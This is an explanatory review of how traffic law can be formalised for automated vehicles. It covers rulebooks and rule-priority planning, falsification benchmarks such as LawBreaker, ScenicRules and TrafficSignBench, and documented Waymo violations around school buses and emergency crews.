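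### Should lawmakers rewrite the rules for machines?

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records the scene around it, which could give a court the evidence to apply an exact rule. Precise rules would also give every manufacturer the same standard to meet, and drafting them would force lawmakers to resolve contradictions like the one over the zipper merge. Schwammberger and Alves want a "Digital Highway Code" for automated vehicles. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021.

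The argument for keeping the law's vague wording is that it covers situations nobody foresaw. "Sufficient distance" adapts to ice, fog and worn tyres without an amendment, whereas an exact figure needs a new clause for each. Separate rules for automated cars could also diverge from those for human drivers, who share the same roads. If automated cars had to keep 36 metres while everyone else kept 15, other drivers would keep cutting in front of them.

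Learning traffic rules from human behaviour would avoid that conflict, but machines could also learn to break the law. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using data only where the legal text was vague. If they had applied their method to the 50-metre rule, which drivers broke in 84.5% of cases, it would have discarded the rule. Even a precise limit may differ from the one the police enforce, and one research group builds in a 5% tolerance on speed for this reason. Manas, Keser and Knoll suggest that the industry may seek a "reasonable AV standard", a legal test that would allow automated vehicles some flexibility.

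Lawmakers could reconcile the two positions by leaving the statute as it is and having a regulator publish official thresholds for automated vehicles, with the conditions in which each one applies. Courts already set such thresholds case by case, as with the 10 km/h for overtaking lorries, but too slowly to cover a whole traffic code. Thresholds work best for distances, speeds and waiting times, and would help much less with an instruction like "watch out for pedestrians", which has no single quantity to measure.

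## What should the vehicle do when requirements conflict?

*ScenicRules* describes two cases from public roads. In Austin, Texas, a scooter rider in the bike lane fell onto the road in front of a Waymo driverless car. The car avoided the rider by swerving into the lane on its left, and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. In the other case, a Tesla that was driving itself entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

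Neither car could satisfy all of its requirements at once. The Waymo car left its lane to protect a person, which few people would object to. The paper interprets the Tesla's manoeuvre as putting passenger comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road, which is much harder to defend. That interpretation may be wrong, because a recording shows which rule a car broke but not why. If the puddle was deep enough to hide a pothole or make the tyres lose grip, avoiding it was partly a matter of safety.

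Engineers can prevent some conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules, as traffic law does for passing a broken-down vehicle. But *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) points out that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable. The vehicle therefore also needs a general method for choosing which rule to break.

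### Hard constraints, weights and priorities

The simplest method is to make every requirement a hard constraint, so that the planner discards any trajectory that breaks one. This suits physical limits such as the maximum steering angle. But if "don't hit the rider" and "stay in lane" are both hard constraints and the car can't stop in time, the planner has no trajectory left to choose.

A planner that uses a weighted sum can always choose a trajectory, even when requirements conflict. It multiplies the size of each violation by a weight, adds up the results and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. The benchmark scores described earlier combine their averaged terms in a similar way.

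When the rules have a priority order, the planner compares trajectories on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

Suppose a car can pass a fallen rider in two ways. It should stay at least 1.5 metres from people and keep to its lane, and clearance has the higher priority. An engineer assigns penalties of 10 per metre of missing clearance and 2 per second across the lane line.

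| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.4 m | 0 s | 4 |
| Move over | 0 m | 3 s | 6 |

With the weighted sum, the car stays in its lane and passes the rider with a gap of only 1.1 metres. The priority order rules out that trajectory because the other one keeps the full clearance.

Doubling the weight on clearance would raise the first total to 8 and correct the choice. But if the car had to spend 5 seconds across the line to get past, the second total would rise to 10, and the close pass would again have the lower total. Halder and colleagues consider this dependence on the scenario one of the main drawbacks of weights.

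### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced a more flexible kind of priority order in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules and a statement of which rules outrank which. They worked at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, and used the method on its cars.

Each rule is a function that gives a violation score to a complete outcome, meaning the movements of the ego vehicle and everyone around it. Zero means full compliance. When the car has to break the rule, the score should still distinguish worse violations from milder ones. For a speed limit, it could be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid a crash. They treat no outcome as infeasible, so the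 car should take the least terrible option even when all of them are terrible.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that y breaks more badly than x does. This definition still works when two rules have equal rank or are incomparable, meaning that the rulebook does not specify their relative rank.

Censi and colleagues give an example in which an obstacle partly blocks the road and the car has four options:

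- a: stop behind the obstacle
- b: squeeze past without leaving the lane
- c: cross the lane line and leave enough room
- d: do the same by a longer path

Getting past the obstacle is the top rule and a short path is the bottom one. Clearance and lane keeping are in between and incomparable. Option a is the worst, and c is better than d because its path is shorter, but the rulebook doesn't rank b against c. A manufacturer can put clearance above lane keeping, which makes c the best option, or the reverse, which makes b the best. Censi and colleagues tried both orders with the planner for their Renault Zoe test car, and it produced the expected path each time.

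Rules of equal rank can be merged into a single score, such as a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that this merging never reverses an existing strict preference between two outcomes, and neither does ranking two incomparable rules or adding a new rule at the bottom. An authority could therefore publish a partial rulebook and let manufacturers complete it in these ways without reversing any preference it had fixed.

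Minimum-violation planning means choosing the trajectory that breaks the rules least, according to the rules' priorities. Halder and colleagues would use it only after the vehicle has failed both to find a trajectory that obeys every rule and to repair one that doesn't. Because the plan breaks rules on purpose, they want a safety operator or a verification program to approve it first. Without approval, the vehicle would carry out its fail-safe trajectory.

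### The error value

*ScenicRules* uses an "error value" to measure how badly a drive breaks a rulebook. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules.

The paper's example has four rules with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. "No collision" has a weight of 8, and clearance on the right has a weight of 1. A drive that breaks both has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, while a drive that breaks every rule except "no collision" has an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

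The error value is a weighted sum, but its weights are powers of two, so breaking one rule adds more than breaking every rule below it combined. This works because each broken rule counts once, however serious the violation. The drawback is that a light scrape and a crash at 50 km/h add the same amount. The benchmark measures severity with separate violation scores.

### Does a rulebook agree with human judgement?

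The *ScenicRules* benchmark has 19 objectives, and there are more than 10³⁵ possible ways to order them. Its developers therefore sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. This is their default order, from highest to lowest priority:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| Road compliance | Keep to the structure of the road |
| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother where there is no immediate danger |
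| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| Precautionary | Reduce risks that could arise later |
| Progress | Reach the destination |
| Comfort | Give passengers a smooth ride |

Under the default order, a car should drive through a harmless puddle rather than enter the oncoming lane. Users can change the order to suit the situation. An ambulance on duty might put progress above road compliance, and a car with weakened brakes should give more priority to precautionary and safety-enhancing rules.

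The developers tested the order on the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which has 92 traffic scenarios with several possible trajectories each. People had compared the trajectories in pairs and chosen the one they preferred. In one pair, for example, eight people chose the first trajectory and two chose the second. A statistical model combined these votes into an overall preference for each pair.

The rulebook agreed with the overall preference in 80.9% of pairs, close to the median annotator's rate of about 84%. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the same kind of data, reached 82.3%, and an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree reached 78.4%. Tuning the thresholds in the *ScenicRules* objectives raised its agreement to 81.8%.

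This test left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset, so it provides no evidence on whether people would put those two groups last, which is the question the puddle case raises.

The developers also searched for the best order in each scenario, always keeping the safety-critical group at the top. Agreement rose to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap places and to 86.0% when any two could. This suggests that people's priorities depend on the situation. But the developers appear to have used the same judgements to choose the orders and to measure agreement, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

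The wording of a rule also affects the result. The developers tried three alternative definitions and counted how often the preferred trajectory changed and how often a different rule decided the comparison.

| Definition | Agreement | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up all clearance violations instead of using the largest | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
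| Classify vehicles as ahead, left or right by the ego vehicle's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road, not the whole car | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

With the second alternative, agreement hardly changed, but the deciding rule was different in 251 comparisons. An investigator who wanted to know why a car chose one manoeuvre over another could therefore find different reasons under two rulebooks that almost always lead to the same choice.

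### Searching for failures with a rulebook

The developers then used falsification to test two driving agents in a simulator. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. For each scenario, the search program tried 30 combinations of settings, such as speeds and braking forces, and used the error values to help choose the next combination. In the table, an error value of 1 means that the agent broke every rule.

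| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.13 |
| | Neural network | 96.9% | 0.13 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.12 |
| | Neural network | 97.7% | 0.16 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.47 |
| | Neural network | 96.5% | 0.25 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.27 |
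| | Neural network | 92.7% | 0.11 |

Error values are a better guide to danger than the share of runs that broke a rule, because drifting from the centre of the lane may add as much to that share as a crash. In common scenarios with only vehicles, the neural network broke a rule far more often than the rule-based planner, but their average error values were almost the same. In the near-accidents, the rule-based planner did much worse.

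The same scenario could also produce different failures. In one scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path at a junction. With some settings the ego vehicle hit the car, and with others it swerved clear but left the drivable area and ended up on the wrong side. Unlike a simple pass-or-fail test, a priority order can rank the second failure as less serious. Both agents are basic, and the developers leave more advanced ones to future work.

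### Planning with priorities in real time

The usual way to plan with a strict order of rules is to optimise the top rule, then optimise the second without making the first any worse, and continue down the list. This requires a separate optimisation for each rule. Halder and colleagues need only one. They divide the possible violations of each rule into numbered intervals, then pack the interval numbers into one binary number, with the highest-priority rule first. The planner then finds the trajectory with the smallest number.

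In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the rules in order of priority are no collision, progress and lane keeping. The three intervals are packed into one number, which is 32 times the collision interval, plus 4 times the progress interval, plus the lane interval.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
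| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, get furthest, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The first two trajectories stray equally far from the lane, so standard STL robustness, which does not measure duration, would give them the same score for lane keeping. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that combines the size and duration of a violation.

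They tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the sequential method. The sequential method also found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios, partly because their implementation discarded every sampled trajectory that worsened a higher-ranked rule. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical.

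The planner is not yet fast enough to replan at every 0.2-second step. It samples a limited number of trajectories, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best one, and it assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. Nobody has yet tested it on a real car.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, achieved a higher speed by only approximating the priority order. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out only the first step. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and penalises the square of each violation, with weights of 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulations, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

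The controller replans ten times a second, and a typical plan takes 28 milliseconds. The slowest took 5.74 seconds, but a time limit reduced the maximum to 104 milliseconds. The controller reached the limit in 11.9% of cases and then used the best plan it had found so far.

Even such widely spaced weights don't guarantee the order. Squaring makes the penalty for small violations very low, so exceeding the road-edge limit by 1 millimetre adds a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.001² = 100, the same as exceeding the comfort limit on braking by 1 m/s². The controller could therefore accept a tiny safety violation for a smoother ride, and Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim formal safety.

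In simulations of 150 complex scenarios from Waymo recordings, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human drivers and about 91.5% and 91.8% for two other planners. When all four tiers were weighted equally at 10⁴, the gap between the controller and the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 10⁸ widened the gap to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the ordering, not from larger penalties.

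Some results were worse than the average. Compliance fell by 2.9 points on the rule against driving onto non-traversable surfaces and by 2.3 points on speed limits, mostly in scenes where the controller's path differed most from the human's. The percentages also count as compliant every moment when a rule doesn't apply. And the controller used the recorded human path as a weak guide, which wouldn't be available on a new journey.

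The controller records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle, so after an incident an engineer could see which requirement it had relaxed. It relaxed the route rule in about 17% of steps and the collision margin in 2.5%.

### Who should set the order?

Researchers currently decide for themselves how to rank the rules, and some of their choices are questionable. In Halder and colleagues' list of 12 rules, staying in lane outranks giving way at a junction. Hajieghrary and colleagues put following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort, although they describe their version of that rule as deliberately crude. Mehdipour and colleagues suggest, as an example, ranking pedestrian clearance above lane keeping and lane keeping above the speed limit.

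Censi and colleagues want regulations, not engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. These regulations would be national and global and based on informed public debate, and manufacturers would decide the rest. This division is sensible, and rulebooks suit it because they can leave the less important priorities open. A complete rulebook would still take a lot of work. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". The only priority they consider settled is that human safety comes first.

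Surveys like the Reasonable Crowd could inform the debate, but a majority may prefer a manoeuvre that is illegal, or unfair to a minority of road users. If the best order of priority changes with the situation, a regulator would also have to define when each order applies.

### Tiny gains and large losses

Ranking rules in a strict order can produce absurd choices when violations vary continuously. Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories. The first violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, while the second violates them by 3.006 and 2. Under a strict order, the first is chosen because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, even though its violation of the lower rule is 50 times larger. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, the car might never set off, because driving always carries some risk.

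Their intervals solve most of this problem. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall in the same interval, the higher-priority rule is tied and the lower-priority rule decides. For speeding, they suggest that exceeding the limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could count as equivalent, while exceeding it by 10 km/h should count as much worse.

But two almost identical violations can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and choosing the boundaries takes the same kind of judgement as choosing weights, although a regulator would probably find "up to 1 km/h over" easier to discuss than a weight of 20. Intervals can also be too coarse. Halder and colleagues gave collisions only one interval in their traffic tests, so the collision rule didn't distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash. Several intervals of impact energy would avoid this.

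### Should fault matter?

In one *ScenicRules* scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle. The default rulebook favours swerving or changing lanes to restore clearance, but most annotators preferred the vehicle to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. *ScenicRules* suggests distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause. That seems right for clearance, because an abrupt swerve could surprise other people nearby.

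Fault is more controversial when a crash is unavoidable. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One was on the wrong side of the road, in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the oncoming lane. The car could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop.

With a wrong-way vehicle approaching in the car's lane, the planner's choice depended on how it ranked collisions. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

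Swerving makes the impact gentler but shifts it to somebody who did nothing wrong. A rule that always puts fault first protects that person by keeping the car in its lane, but it also requires the car to choose a fatal crash that is someone else's fault over a minor one that is its own. A better order would rank crashes first by severity of injury, grouped into fairly broad intervals, and use fault to decide between crashes in the same interval. This would also fit the German requirement, described earlier, that a vehicle's accident-prevention system reduce damage regardless of who is at fault.

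## Do current driving systems meet these specifications?

Engineers can test a driving system against a formula by using falsification, with robustness guiding the search. The test has to be closed-loop, meaning the system's actions change what it encounters next. On a fixed recording, a car that brakes late receives the same next image as one that brakes early, so a small mistake never grows into a violation.

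A typical search repeats four steps:

1. Generate a set of scenarios, each with its own settings for the weather and for the starting points and speeds of other road users.
2. Run the driving system in each scenario and record the trace.
3. Compute the robustness of each trace.
4. Keep the scenarios with the lowest robustness, then alter and recombine their settings to make the next set.

Suppose the formula is "speed always below 80 km/h", and the car's top speeds in three scenarios are 60, 71 and 78 km/h. The robustness values are 20, 9 and 2. All three traces pass, but the program builds on the third scenario because it came closest to a violation. If a variant of that scenario makes the car reach 85 km/h, the robustness is −5 and the search has found a violation.

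### LawBreaker

Many early test programs checked only that the car arrived without a collision, so a car could pass even if it ran every red light. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) searches for violations of China's traffic regulations. It expresses the rules in a language based on STL, using terms that describe what the driver sees, such as "traffic light ahead" or "pedestrian with priority ahead". The same formula therefore works on any map, whereas an earlier language needed the identity of each traffic light and a new formula for each scenario.

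Under Sun and colleagues' rule for yellow lights, a car that has already reached the stop line must be moving within two time steps, and a car still short of the line must stop within three. They chose these limits because the regulations don't specify any.

A car can break this rule by hesitating or by rushing, and these faults need different repairs. A search that minimizes the robustness of the whole rule might keep finding whichever fault is easier to trigger. LawBreaker therefore splits each formula into the separate ways of breaking it and looks for a trace of each. For example, "always, if A or B, then C" can fail because A occurs without C or because B occurs without C.

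Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They found violations of 14 of the 24 rules that they could test, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents. Apollo had these faults, among others:

- It rushed through a yellow light when it had room to stop, and crashed.
- It hesitated at the stop line on yellow and then crossed on red.
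- It misjudged the distance to a turning bus while overtaking and hit it.
- It drove fast in heavy rain and fog.
- It stayed put at a green light, or circled without ever reaching its destination.

Apollo 6.0 broke all 14 rules and had 96 of the accidents, while the older 5.0 broke 12 rules and had 77. Sun and colleagues attribute 6.0's worse results to a deep-learning model that makes it drive more aggressively. The simulator gave both versions the exact positions of surrounding objects, so poor perception doesn't explain the failures.

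The guided search was only slightly better than random testing. In runs of 420 test cases, it found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 possible ways to break the rules, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo, while random testing found 15 to 24. One likely reason for the small difference is that many terms in the formulas can only be true or false, such as whether the indicator is on, so the robustness value can't show that a car was close to using its indicator.

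Researchers have since found other uses for rule checkers. *ScenicRules* uses them to rank failures by priority, and two studies from 2026 use them to compare and train planners.

### TrafficSignBench

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built *TrafficSignBench*, a benchmark with automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs from the Russian traffic rules, which follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. About 92% of the signs have an equivalent in the other convention countries they examined. Some signs share a test, so the benchmark has 29 scenario types.

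The scenes use real road layouts from Moscow, and obeying the sign always requires a deliberate decision. In a give-way scene, a line of cars sets off along the main road just as the ego vehicle approaches. In a routing scene, the shortest route to the destination is illegal, but there is a longer legal one. Of the 29,000 scenes, 5,800 are for testing and use maps that don't appear in training.

A run succeeds only if the vehicle obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Without the second condition, a car that crashed on its way to the sign could count as obeying it.

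The 17 planners are eight standard ones, the same eight with hand-written rules for the signs, and one trained on compliant driving. The standard planners succeeded in only 2.9–9.0% of runs. The table shows five of the 17, and its last four columns give success rates for signs about priority, speed, obstacles and routing.

| Planner | Arrives | Obeys sign and arrives | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing |
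|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| PlanT-2, trained to imitate experts | 56.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best simple car-following model | 51.8% | 9.0% | 17.4% | 34.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| PlanT-2 after training on compliant driving | 74.8% | 72.3% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% |
| CaRL with hand-written rules | 81.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% |

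Of the standard planners, CaRL reached its destination most often but had the lowest success rate. Overall, ranking the planners by collision rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success rate. But collision rates were almost unrelated to success on routing signs, because driving the wrong way down an empty one-way street causes no collision.

### Could the untrained planners see the signs?

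According to Smirnova and colleagues, the standard planners have no explicit access to traffic rules. The car-following models react only to traffic. Before training PlanT-2 on compliant driving, the researchers extended its inputs to include each sign's type and a memory of the sign currently in force.

The low scores therefore show how often a planner complies with a sign through its usual driving or by chance, not how it responds to signs in its input. Routing scenes are especially hard without sign information because the obvious route is illegal, though a real vehicle's map would usually include one-way streets and banned turns.

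CaRL's results support this reading. Its success rate rose from 2.9% to 80.0% with the same neural network when hand-written rules constrained its actions. It could already carry out most of the legal manoeuvres once the rules specified which ones were legal.

The researchers created PlanT-2's training examples by running all eight rule-following planners on 23,200 training scenes. They discarded every run that disobeyed the traffic sign or failed to arrive, then kept at most two of the remaining runs per scene, chosen for speed and comfort. PlanT-2 learned to imitate these 36,828 trajectories.

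The rise from 5.9% to 72.3% combines the effects of new inputs and new training examples. When the researchers hid the sign types in 580 test scenes, the trained planner's success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which shows that it relied on them. The test does not show how well a planner would do if it had trained on the same examples without ever seeing a sign.

After training, the planner still disobeyed the sign in 3.4% of runs, and in about a quarter it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. With one mandatory-direction sign, it complied in every run but succeeded in only 36%, because it crashed in 37.5% and left the road in 28.5%. Across all scenes it collided in 12% of runs, a lower rate than any standard planner's. The scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so these collision rates don't estimate crash rates on real roads.

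### Training on the UK Highway Code

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in images and text and puts out driving commands. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained one on three rules based on the UK Highway Code:

- **Safe speed:** stay below the lowest of the speeds that suit the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility.
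- **Following distance:** keep at least the normal stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle.
- **Giving way:** start slowing for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority at crossings and junctions.

Using only the largest factor is questionable. If a wet road doubles the required distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, the required distance on a wet road is the same in fog as in clear air.

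The model first learned to imitate a rule-based driver on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. In the second stage, it generated four actions for each image. A simple motion model projected each action a short way ahead, and a program scored the action +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for compliance, minus a penalty for departing from the rule-based driver's action. The ranges in the last column of the table cover three versions of this second stage.

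| Check | Compliance after imitation | After rule-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe speed in poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Giving way | 0% | 86–100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.3–97.6% |

The model sped on icy roads because the driver it imitated had done so. Rule-based training corrected this fault, which better imitation would have reproduced more faithfully. The figure is less certain. The paper describes collecting data in clear and rainy weather, and a vision-language model labelled the road surfaces, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet.

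The gains on following distance were small. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the required gap, which keeps changing with the other vehicle's speed and the conditions. The testing method probably contributed too, because if the car in a recorded image is already much too close, no single action can restore the gap within a short projection.

In the ablation tests, violations of the giving-way rule rose from 0% to 6.1% when the researchers removed that rule from the reward. Violations of the same rule also rose to 5.4% with only the speed rule removed and to 4.4% with only the distance rule removed. These last two increases are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

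In this open-loop test, the model predicted actions for about 3,600 images but never drove the car, so its errors couldn't accumulate. When going straight, the most compliant version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, while the other two braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. The reward contained no term for progress, so the most compliant version may have learned to drive too slowly. Checking this would require a test in which it drives complete routes.

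### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities, and their violations leave public records. The best-documented case concerns Waymo and school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop signals on and stay stopped. As a formula:

G (stopped for school bus → (v = 0 U signals off))

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, past the extended stop arm and close to children who were getting off.

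In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its vehicles are designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car was waiting for a bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and make it move off. The feature was older, but the fault appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what others intend to do.

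Two requirements had conflicted, and the software wrongly put getting out of the bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it. The fix reversed that order. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had recorded 19 by early December, including five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

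NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes another case, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The right priority order could not have prevented this, because the software was working from a false answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

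In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Both can be true, because the later incidents may all date from the winter, and because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The inquiry is not a finding against the company, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses.

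### Other violations

Waymo's cars have also received 83 parking tickets in Austin since 2024, totaling $9,325, according to city records cited in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*. Most were for stopping in tow-away zones. The largest fine, $519, was for using a space reserved for disabled drivers. Police had one car towed after it partly blocked a railway crossing. The average ticket was about $112, which a large company could easily treat as an operating expense.

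In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. In privately owned cars, a driver must supervise this software, so it isn't an ADS as defined here, and the driver shares responsibility for any violation.

### Blocked emergency crews

A stationary car satisfies most safety rules but can still do harm. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from the senator's office, describes two cases in California. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire, and a police officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, and emergency crews who contacted the companies waited up to 53 minutes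 for help. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance after a fatal shooting outside a bar.

Each of the 1,500 cars may have satisfied a single-vehicle formula for a safe stop, but the harm came from so many stopping at once. A specification would have to cover the whole fleet to prevent this, for example by limiting how many cars may block streets in one district.

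Under California rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to an autonomous vehicle company, and the company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Violations can lead to the company's permit being restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, but FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the law sets no specific fines for repeated citations.

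Emergency crews can also declare an area off limits electronically. This duty has a deadline, so it looks easy to formalise:

G (area closed → F≤120s (vehicle outside area))

But the two news reports describe the requirement differently. FOX LA reports that the company must make the vehicle detour or leave within two minutes. California Insider reports that officials ask the company to "direct" its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. If the deadline applies only to the company's instruction, a car stuck behind a fire engine for five minutes complies with the requirement, even though it violates the formula above.

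Another California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Texas responded to similar incidents with rules on licensing, emergency response plans and oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

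### How can a fleet crash less and still break rules?

*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes Waymo's claim that its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Kusano and other Waymo researchers reported a similar figure, 92% fewer, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Their study covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, before the school-bus fault appeared.

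The school-bus violations are consistent with these figures because few violations end in a crash. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Even if one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 12 passes would be expected to cause 0.012 collisions, so a fault like this would barely change the crash rate before it killed someone.

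Humans and software also fail in different ways. Many human crashes involve alcohol, tiredness or distraction, none of which affects software. But every car running the same software version has the same faults and will repeat them whenever the same situation arises. A fleet can therefore be much better than people at avoiding common crashes and worse at obeying one particular rule. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse around school buses without knowing how many stopped buses they met. People break this rule too, as five other vehicles did when they passed the bus in Austin.

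In the recall report, Waymo argues that the car's sensors and collision avoidance kept working while it drove past a bus. This makes the violation less dangerous than if a driver had passed the bus without noticing it. But a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop, which is why the law requires drivers to wait.

A collision also doesn't necessarily mean that the car broke a traffic rule. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver would probably slow to below the speed limit in those conditions. Crash rates and rule compliance therefore need separate evidence.

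### What does a passed test show?

A passed test shows that the system obeyed the formula in the simulated scenarios tested. How far that result applies to real driving depends on how well the scenarios cover the operational design domain and how realistic the simulator is.

Tests usually fall far short of covering all the traffic rules. Sun and colleagues identified 60 Chinese rules that constrain an automated vehicle. They could express 57 of them as formulas but could test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. They couldn't test any of the 12 motorway rules.

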